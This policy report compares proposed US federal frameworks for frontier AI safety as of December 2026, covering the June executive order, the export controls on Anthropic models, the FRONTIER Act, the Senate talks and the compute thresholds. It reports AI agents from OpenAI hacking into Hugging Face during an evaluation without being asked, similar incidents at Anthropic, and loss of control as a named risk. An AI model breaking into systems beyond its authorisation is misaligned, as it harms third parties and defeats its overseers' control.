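# Federal Frameworks for Frontier AI Safety: What They Must Cover and How the Proposals for Democratic Oversight Compare

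## What governs frontier AI in the United States now?

Frontier AI means the most capable current general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer expert questions in biology or chemistry and operate a computer for a user. As of December 6, 2026, the United States has no federal statute on their safety. Company promises, government testing by agreement, three state laws and a June 2026 executive order partly fill this gap. Members of Congress, AI companies and policy groups have drafted laws to fill the rest. Understanding their disagreements requires some knowledge of how companies build these models and which rules already apply.

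### How a frontier model comes into use

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, defines frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". A model that met this definition two years ago may therefore not meet it now. The think tank puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly ahead of other American developers, and says that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are also building frontier models. Legislators need a more fixed definition, and have usually based it on the amount of computing used to train a model. The usual threshold is 10^26 FLOPs, where a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.

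The developer first trains the model on huge quantities of text, code and images, using a data center full of specialized chips for weeks or months. During training, software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Employees then use the model inside the company, for example to write code or run experiments, and this can begin long before any customer sees it. Developers often release the model gradually, first as a preview for selected partners and then for general access through an app or a paid connection. Some developers publish the weights, which lets anyone copy and alter the model and leaves the developer unable to withdraw it.

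Throughout this process, the developer knows much that outsiders cannot find out. It holds the weights, the training records and the results of its own tests, including tests of early versions that lack the final safeguards, and it sees how the model behaves during internal use. Outsiders have the released product and whatever the company chooses to publish. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, and that Anthropic later confirmed three such incidents of its own. In each case, the company that ran the models had the fullest account of what they had done. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) addresses this gap, arguing for verifiable evidence in place of "institutional faith".

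Most of the proposals for a federal law name four risks. A model could give a small group the expertise it lacks to make a biological weapon or another weapon capable of mass casualties. It could find and exploit software flaws faster than defenders repair them, allowing many more people to mount serious cyberattacks. It could also act outside the control of its developer or user, which specialists call loss of control. Finally, AI that does AI research could speed up the development of its successors, leaving people less time to notice and correct the other dangers.

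### Promises, testing by agreement and state law

The oldest layer of governance is voluntary. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made commitments to the White House on testing and security. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, which explain how a developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. Federal law still lets a company write its own safety framework, judge its own compliance and revise the framework at will. President Donald Trump has spoken favorably of this approach. At the end of September 2026 he was asked whether the technology executives around him believed that no guardrails were necessary. He replied that there was a belief in "tremendous self-regulation" and said the Justice Department and the FBI could deal with wrongdoing, according to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'*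 (2026). He set out no specific new requirements. Chief executives signed a safety pledge at about the same time, the newsletter writer Ruiz noted in *Trump renamed AI "Super Intelligence"*.

A second layer is testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. CAISI has no power to demand a model, so it works by agreement with companies. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, and it has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk reported in *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026 under agreements that provide for pre-release evaluations and joint research, according to NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National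 Security Testing*. Meta still had no agreement in late June, when *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) described White House pressure on it to submit its models as the others did.

In the fall of 2026, the administration replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage, though some experts consider the new label more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*). CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but most of the proposals use the older name. On the renamed center's page, NIST commits it to unclassified evaluations and to "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The examples do not include loss of control or automated AI research. The center also examines foreign models, for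 which it may not need an agreement with the developer. It assessed GLM-5.2, for example, after the Chinese company Z.ai had published the model's weights.

Only states have enacted binding safety rules written for frontier developers. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it has been in force since January 1, 2026. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, with heavier duties for those that also have annual revenue above $500 million. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Amendments in 2026 brought its coverage close to California's, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which also concerns large frontier developers. It is uncertain how long these laws will stand, because President Trump directed federal agencies in December 2025 to challenge state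 regulation of AI.

### The executive order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. According to the Center for American Progress, those abilities set off the process that led to Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which Trump signed on June 2. The order is short, and much of it concerns the defense of computer systems. Section 2 gives agencies 30 days to strengthen their networks and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. It also provides for a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, in which government and industry would find software flaws and coordinate repairs. Section 4 prioritizes prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

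In section 3, the part that matters for frontier developers, Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to build two things.

One is a classified benchmarking process in which officials are to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the NSA makes the designation after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science and technology assistant and the head of CISA. Developers and researchers learn of the assessments "as appropriate". Because the measure is cyber capability, the order would not, on a plain reading, cover a model that was exceptionally good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking.

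The other is a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development would count as covered. The developer can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that will receive the model early, with the aim of securing critical infrastructure. The access period comes before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which may be well before the public can use it, though press accounts commonly describe it as a period before public release. The order sets no minimum length for this access. It also doesn't specify any test that the government must run, or any consequence if a model does badly.

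Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. A writer at Just Security, a law and policy journal, pointed out that the President could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement anyway without a new statute from Congress or an existing one to base it on, which the order does not invoke. The clause applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves whatever authority agencies already hold under other laws, a reservation that soon became important.

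### What the administration has done since

On June 12, ten days after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter to Anthropic under the export-control laws. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter required a license for any export, re-export or in-country transfer of the company's Mythos and Fable models, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm called the step unprecedented. Export law can treat a foreign national's access as an export even inside the United States. A company that serves the general public cannot easily sort its users by citizenship, which is probably why the rule also ended public access in the United States. Forlini reported that the government had "effectively" taken the two models off the market, and then worked with Anthropic to strengthen their security.

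The department withdrew the controls at the end of June. Lutnick attributed the decision to a new evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted, Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Shortly before that, on June 26, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. The company said the government had requested the limit, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because OpenAI had planned an open launch. OpenAI released the model generally on July 9, after the administration reportedly approved it. On July 21 Google said it had also shown the government a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, before release.

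On August 3, a White House official said that the voluntary framework was complete and on time, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, as Axios reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials went through it with companies including Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, but they do not intend to publish it. According to a second Axios report, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), only companies that take part will receive the details, and it was unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner. The order makes the benchmarking secret but does not classify the framework, so the administration chose to withhold it.

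Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected on X that the country could not have "secret, voluntary rules" for so important a technology. In September, a coalition of groups from left and right called for the framework to be published. Stan (2026) argued in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the secrecy favored large companies, which had seen the rules, over open-source developers, who had largely missed the preview. The AI Now Institute, in *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, inferred from leaks that the framework omits many core safety concerns. That is hard to confirm while the text is private, though it would fit an order whose threshold is based on cyber capability. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on October 13, when Conner (2026) listed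 unresolved issues in *The Many Open Questions*, including which models the framework covers.

Some of the work has moved toward the intelligence agencies and the White House. The NSA has taken a key role in the testing program, and its deputy director declined to name the participating companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). In November the Associated Press learned that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence (*AP sources*, PBS News, 2026).

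Whether these arrangements are still voluntary is disputed. The Center for American Progress considers them a de facto licensing system, as does *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation whose author had predicted this when Trump signed the order and saw the Fable and GPT-5.6 episodes as confirmation. The events of June and July largely support this view. One company lost its product for more than two weeks, and a competitor then delayed a launch at officials' request. But two episodes in one summer are weak evidence of a standing system, and outsiders cannot check the framework for the terms that would settle the question. Even the Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objects to the lack of published criteria, court review and any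 role for Congress.

### What federal law leaves out

The June letter shows that the federal government can, in some circumstances, take a model off the market using a power that Congress designed to control exports. Such a license requirement applies to the transfer of a model or of access to it. It does not readily apply to training or to internal use by American employees, and it requires no safety test. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* also objects that companies can lose a flagship product with little warning, under criteria that the public has never seen. It calls for legislation partly because a later president can undo executive measures as easily as this one made them.

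No federal statute requires a developer to test a frontier model for catastrophic risk, to report a critical safety incident such as the theft of model weights or a loss of control, or to stop training or using a model that its own staff have found to be dangerous. A company that discovers a dangerous capability in a model it uses only in-house can keep using the model without telling the federal government, and it would not break any federal law on AI safety. After the summer's hacking incidents, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, said that voluntary company reports had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory incident reporting, power to investigate and a clearer view of internal deployments.

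## Which federal frameworks have been proposed, and by whom?

Members of Congress, AI companies, the White House and an advocacy group have proposed about a dozen plans for a federal framework, most of them since June 2026. Many build on laws that California, New York and Illinois had already passed. The plans differ on whether someone outside the company should also judge if its precautions are good enough, and whether the government should have the power to step in when they are not.

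### Two starting points

In an early framework from September 2023, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed that an independent body license the companies that develop the most sophisticated models. The framework, published by Blumenthal's office, also called on Congress to limit transfers of advanced models to China and Russia and to require transparency from developers. On September 29, 2025, the two senators introduced a narrower bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of the most advanced models to take part in a Department of Energy testing program and bar them from deploying a model unless they did. Neither chamber has passed it. The Senate has moved faster on narrower AI questions. In January 2026 it passed a bill from Senator Richard Durbin that would let victims of sexually explicit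 deepfakes sue, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026).

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on the same day that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill, and federal drafters have since borrowed far more from SB 53 than from theirs. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, a year earlier. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, found the same pattern across the states, where the most demanding bills failed and modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. The three laws that passed share a core of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A federal bill that copies them is easier to pass but changes less, because the leading companies had already agreed to do much of what it requires.

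At first, the White House mainly wanted federal law to override state AI laws. Its March 2026 legislative framework asked Congress to preempt state rules on AI development and recommended relying on existing agencies rather than creating a new AI regulator. Congress has not enacted these recommendations. They came out shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos, and Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes a "remarkable shift" in the policy debate after that announcement, most visible among Trump administration officials who had previously dismissed the national security risks.

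### Plans that build on the state laws

Two companies and two members of Congress published plans within nine days in early June. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) appeared on June 2, the day Trump signed the executive order. Under the company's approach, which it calls "reverse federalism," states try out the rules first, and Congress then adopts them nationally and preempts state laws on the same risks. OpenAI would also make CAISI permanent and increase its funding. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend safeguards, but the developer would keep the final decision. Agencies would also prepare society for attacks that evaluations fail to prevent. The company gives priority to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI development accelerated by AI, because policymakers have no reliable way to measure it.

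By September OpenAI was lobbying Congress in public and in private, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026). In *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology criticizes the plan for presenting its obligations as a list when they are really a sequence "with unstated prerequisites". For example, the plan's severe-risk evaluations and outside audits depend on methods that nobody has yet developed. OpenAI partly anticipates this, since the plan would give CAISI new duties only as the center gained staff and expertise. But the plan would let a developer release a model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline, so a weak CAISI would leave developers with nearly as much freedom as they have now.

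On June 4 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act for comment, before introducing it as a bill. The draft covered workforce development, AI literacy, cybersecurity and international standards, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) identifies the rules on frontier models as the most important part for many companies. The sponsors proposed national rules close to those of the three states in return for a three-year bar on state regulation of model development. Trahan's office described the state safety laws as "federalized", but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) observed that the draft does not distinguish this from preemption.

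The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists the independent verification organization (IVO) among the terms the draft defines. An IVO is a private body that would judge whether a developer's safety measures are adequate. In 2023, Hawley and Blumenthal had already wanted an outside body to judge developers. Obernolte and Trahan added the idea to rules modeled largely on the state laws.

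Two advocacy groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI, attacked the draft's preemption. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported objections from industry, civil society and labor. Bullock, who works at LawAI and wanted a federal law, considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good as written. His objection helps explain why the sponsors narrowed the preemption before they introduced a bill.

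Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), the third of the June plans, came out on June 10. It would require developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, bring in independent evaluators, publish the results and answer to a government agency. Like OpenAI's plan, it includes a program to make society more resilient to biological and cyber attacks. OpenAI would leave the decision to release a model with the developer, whereas Anthropic wants the government to have some way to "block or deter deployment" of models that pose a significant catastrophic risk. Anthropic gives legislators a list of possible methods and safeguards without choosing among them, and says it is more confident about some parts of its plan than others. It also opposes preemption unless Congress first enacts rules at least as strong as those in its plan.

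Google has also issued a blueprint, so all three leading American developers have published plans for federal rules. None of these plans binds the company that wrote it.

### Bills that add a power to intervene

After the Hugging Face hack became public in July, some members of Congress wanted the government to be able to stop a model as well as get information about it. A House "kill switch" bill, which the Washington Examiner covered on July 23, would authorize the government to shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The bill is still a proposal.

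Obernolte introduced a much fuller bill, H.R. 9925, the same day. Its short name, the FRONTIER Act, stands for Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting. It had five original cosponsors, including Trahan and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The sponsors kept the frontier provisions of the June draft and dropped the rest. The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the result as still "a visibility bill at heart", but with "a big stick attached". It lists what remained: transparency, independent audits, incident reporting, an emergency authority for the government, and preemption limited to three functions.

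The phrase fits most of the text, since much of the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) concerns documents that developers must publish or reports that they must send to the Commerce Department, as in the state laws. But the IVOs' role goes beyond visibility. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), an IVO would assess each of the very largest developers on both its safety framework and how well it reduces the risks it detects. A company could therefore follow its own published framework fully and still receive a poor assessment.

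Some Democrats wanted to add to the bill. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia pressed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models, prompted by the Hugging Face incident, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. He had little time, since the House planned to sit for only one week before the elections. Neither chamber has passed the bill.

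Three senators were meanwhile working on their own bill: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. They came close to agreement in the summer, but disputes with Anthropic held it up, according to a Punchbowl report relayed by Newsquawk in *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*. Anthropic wanted the bill to require developers to disclose risks publicly, and objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing injunction power. That objection may be less inconsistent than it looks with the company's own call for a way to block unsafe models, because the safeguards on its June menu included a rule that the agency must go to court to obtain a remedy, and the department had just taken two Anthropic models off the market by letter.

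Cruz canceled a committee session on the bill before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. The talks regained momentum in September, after an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Sources cited in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) said the senators' bill was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027.

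The negotiators have published no text, and most of what is known about the terms comes from unnamed aides and others close to the talks. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported for Reuters that the bill would create a "duty of care", a legal obligation to design AI products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of some models, let companies challenge the decision in federal court, and stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks. Three days later, in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026), an aide described the duty as a requirement to demonstrate reasonable precautions. A duty of care would depart further from the state laws than the FRONTIER Act's reporting rules do, because it concerns how a company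 designs its models, whatever the company's own safety framework contains.

It was also harder to agree on. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, found the senators divided over how far to go. Their public statements suggest some of the differences. Cruz spoke of catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats". Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test for dangerous cyber capabilities as well. Her position is close to the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, since the Energy Department oversees most of those laboratories. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with "government experts", a less specific term. The main dispute was over who would run the tests, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

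By September 29 the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck", the weeks between the election and the new Congress. "I'm frustrated by that," he said.

### Calls for stricter rules, and for none

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has published conditions for a federal law rather than a bill. One is a "fair and clearly defined procedure" for restricting or pausing a model when its developer breaks clear standards or the model poses substantial risks to the public. Another is independent assurance that the standards work and that companies meet them. The Great American AI Act draft partly met the condition on independent assurance, but ARI still opposed it because of its effect on state law. Outside review alone is therefore unlikely to win safety groups' support.

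*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, goes further than the company's June framework. His outline for legislation includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators stationed inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. He also proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is used to help build its successor. The June framework mostly covers models already in use, while the November outline also covers the training of new ones. Amodei opposes a general pause. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed his earlier call, in September, for a slowdown.

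Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies are helping to write rules that will protect them from smaller competitors. Sacks had made the same charge against Anthropic in October 2025. Investors and industry groups make a related case against new rules for frontier developers. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, for example, has long argued that the law should punish harmful uses of AI, not regulate how models are developed, and that a patchwork of state rules hurts start-ups most.

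The charge of regulatory capture is strongest against laws that only require what the largest companies already do, because those companies would have to change little. It is weaker against the FRONTIER Act, which Franklin defended as a measure for "the handful of companies" at the frontier. A start-up that builds products on someone else's model would have no obligations under the bill unless its own further training passed the computing threshold. The argument for regulating only harmful uses works when a person sets out to do harm with a model, but when humans lose control of a model, there may be no such person. For example, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation without any customer asking them to.

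### The November elections

On November 3, Democrats won control of both the House and the Senate. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, cited an Associated Press count showing that at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts had changed hands. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, wrote the next morning that the party might end up with 56 seats in the Senate and as many as 261 in the House, and that strong AI legislation now looked much more likely. But he saw little sign that AI had decided people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures, so the new majority cannot easily claim a mandate for any particular frontier AI law.

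Democrats will chair the committees from January and set their agendas. The chairs can also subpoena companies and officials, as Bracy (2026) noted in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*. Cruz will lose the chair of the Commerce Committee, where the Senate bill stalled. Cantwell, its senior Democrat, is next in line to lead it, which improves the prospects for mandatory government testing.

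On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), said the bill would require safety frameworks, incident reports and greater transparency, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Maloy stressed that "an outside set of eyes" would check the companies' work. The sponsors have not yet introduced the bill, and Beyer said they were still seeking advice on the text from experts and the relevant committees.

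The SAFE AI outline resembles the FRONTIER Act in most of its elements but differs sharply on the states, which could adopt stronger protections of their own. The election may have made that position easier to hold, since Democrats no longer need to give up state laws to have their proposals considered. But the election can't fully explain it, because Beyer was already leading a bipartisan push in mid-September, when Common Dreams published *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'* (2026), and Maloy wants Utah to be able to set its own safeguards. Trahan released revised provisions for the FRONTIER Act on the same day as the outline, so the new Congress is likely to have at least two House plans to consider when it meets.

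President Trump keeps his veto, as Revell (2026) pointed out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. Even on Hashim's highest figures, Democrats would be four votes short of the 60 usually needed to end debate in the Senate, and well short of the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto. Any frontier law will therefore need Republican votes and probably the President's signature. Bills also lapse when a Congress ends, so unless the current one acts before early January, the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill will have to reintroduce them.

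The main proposals, in order of date, stood as follows on December 6, 2026.

| Proposal | Author | Date | Status | Central idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | September 29, 2025 | Introduced in the Senate; not passed | Mandatory federal testing before release |
| White House legislative framework | Trump administration | March 2026 | Recommendations to Congress | Preempt state rules on AI development; create no new regulator |
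| *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* | OpenAI | June 2, 2026 | Company proposal | Make the state laws national and strengthen CAISI |
| Great American AI Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | June 4, 2026 | Discussion draft; source of the FRONTIER Act | National frontier rules in return for three years of preemption |
| *Advanced AI Framework* | Anthropic | June 10, 2026 | Company proposal | Testing, independent evaluators and an agency able to act on the results |
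| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Obernolte (R), with Trahan (D), Franklin (R) and others | July 23, 2026 | Introduced in the House; not passed | Transparency, outside assessment and emergency orders |
| Senate draft | Thune (R), Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | Terms reported September 2026 | No published text; talks stalled in late September | A duty of care and a power to block release |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* | Dario Amodei | November 2026 | Outline in an essay | Controls on training and on the pace of AI-assisted development |
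| SAFE AI Act | Jacobs (D), Maloy (R), Beyer (D) | November 19, 2026 | Outline; bill text to come | Federal minimum rules that states may exceed |
| Revised FRONTIER provisions | Trahan (D) | November 19, 2026 | Proposed changes | Amend the July bill |

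## Which models, companies and harms would be covered?

Most of the proposals identify frontier developers by how much computing went into a model and how much money its developer earns or spends. They then focus on a short list of very large harms. These definitions alone can keep a law from covering what it was meant to cover. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California already had an incident-reporting law in force, but state officials concluded that it did not apply.

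### The computing threshold

The FRONTIER Act would apply to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in California's SB 53. Anthropic proposes 10^25 operations, a tenth as many. OpenAI doesn't specify a threshold. It promises in its blueprint to spare start-ups, but the Institute for Security and Technology calls that protection "asserted rather than engineered", since it depends on where the threshold is set and who would pay for compliance.

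Engineers use the rule of thumb that training compute is about 6 × the number of parameters × the number of training tokens. Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments that make up its training data. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens therefore takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic's plan would cover this model, but the FRONTIER Act would not. The table adds three more hypothetical models and assumes that the developer is large enough to meet Anthropic's financial test.

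| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Anthropic's plan | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 billion | 30 trillion | 9 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 200 billion | 20 trillion | 2.4 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 400 billion | 35 trillion | 8.4 × 10^25 | Yes | Only after further training |
| 500 billion | 40 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

Whether the 400-billion-parameter model crosses the FRONTIER Act's threshold depends on any later training, because the Act counts it along with the original run. If the developer spent another 2 × 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and software rewards its successes, the total would reach 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP and the model would cross the threshold. Without this rule, a developer could avoid the threshold by stopping the first run just short of it and continuing the training under another name.

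The rule is also ambiguous about fine-tuned models. If a start-up lightly fine-tunes a model that another company trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, the start-up might count as a frontier developer under a literal reading. The sponsors probably mean to count only the start-up's own computing, and Congress could clarify this by adding a sentence.

### Company size

The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier developer as any company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations, or starts to, regardless of revenue. The June draft excluded developers with gross revenue of $50 million or less, so a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could have trained frontier models without any duties under the bill. *Congress moves at tech pace* called this the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence was reportedly worth $32 billion and had published very little.

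Heavier duties begin at two higher tiers, whose thresholds include a company's affiliates and cover the previous 36 months. A "large" developer has gross revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion, and the same essay estimates that about five companies qualify. The $50 million threshold averages less than $17 million a year, so spending will usually decide whether a company counts as large. The July bill narrowed the loophole, but because a developer must meet both conditions, a laboratory that spent $20 billion and earned nothing would stay in the lowest tier. It would have to report critical safety incidents, and publish a transparency report if it released a model, but it would not need a safety framework.

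Anthropic's plan would cover a company only if it had more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A laboratory with no revenue could therefore be covered because of its spending. But a company that passed 10^26 FLOP while earning little and spending only $300 million a year would have some duties under the FRONTIER Act and none under Anthropic's plan, so neither test is stricter in every case.

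The House "kill switch" bill would apply to companies with at least $500 million in yearly AI revenue, and generally to models developed with at least $100 million of computing power, according to *House AI kill switch bill unveiled* from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. As computing gets cheaper, a model would need more computing power to reach the $100 million threshold, unless Congress or an agency adjusts it.

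The FRONTIER Act's tiers also have a drafting problem. The bill defines an affiliate only in terms of control "through an intermediary", so a parent company that directly owns a laboratory could argue that its own money does not count. The sponsors almost certainly did not intend this. The bill has other drafting errors, including broken cross-references that *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out.

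### How well computing tracks danger

Training compute appeals to legislators because a developer can calculate it before training begins, without anyone having to agree on how dangerous the model will be. A capability test, like the classified cyber benchmark under the June executive order, measures danger more directly. But the developer learns the result only after building the model, and a poorly designed test can miss a capability.

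Compute is a flawed measure of a model's abilities because small models keep catching up with older large ones. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) describes distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another and obtains powerful abilities with a fraction of the computing. It also covers "mixture of experts" designs, which use only part of the model for each token. The first model in the table could be one of these, with a trillion parameters in total but only 50 billion used for each token. Only those 50 billion enter the compute calculation.

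LawAI adds that a training-compute threshold does not measure inference scaling, the practice of giving a model more computing power while it works on a problem. It also expects the threshold to cover some large systems that turn out to pose few or manageable risks, which the government will want to release from special duties.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) opposes basing regulation on individual models, because powerful AI systems now combine several models with other software. The agents in the Hugging Face attack, for example, ran on more than one OpenAI model. The FRONTIER Act's company tiers partly meet this objection by applying the heaviest duties to a developer's whole operation. However, a developer enters the tiers only by training a model above the computing threshold.

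Any fixed threshold will become outdated, so the power to change it is important. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the thresholds at least every two years, but could only raise them. This is hard to reconcile with the bill's own criteria, which require thresholds that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk. In setting them, the official must consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency", which are a reason to lower the computing threshold. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take only 1.25 × 10^25 after three years, and the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold to cover it.

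Letting the agency raise the threshold but not lower it has some merit. It keeps the agency from extending its reach to small companies, and it lets the agency drop older, well-understood models as more developers pass 10^26. But Congress would have to pass a new statute to lower the threshold, and it has not yet passed a first one. *Congress moves at tech pace* asks the sponsors to let the threshold come down. Anthropic proposes that an agency review the criteria every year and suggests adding a capability threshold later.

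CSIS notes that the EU's thresholds are lower than those in American bills and that the EU can also designate a smaller model that poses a systemic risk. Designation is especially useful for dealing with distillation, because a regulator can cover one dangerous model without covering every other model of its size. But designation also gives officials more discretion, which American developers have reason to fear after the export-control letter of June.

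### Open-weight and foreign models

The FRONTIER Act has no exemption for open-weight models. Making a model available for others to copy or modify counts as deployment. If a developer first sells access to a model and later publishes its weights, the bill treats the publication as a substantial modification, which requires a new transparency report. The bill's definitions work less well once the weights are public. For example, unauthorized access to model weights is a reportable incident, but nobody needs authorization to download published weights.

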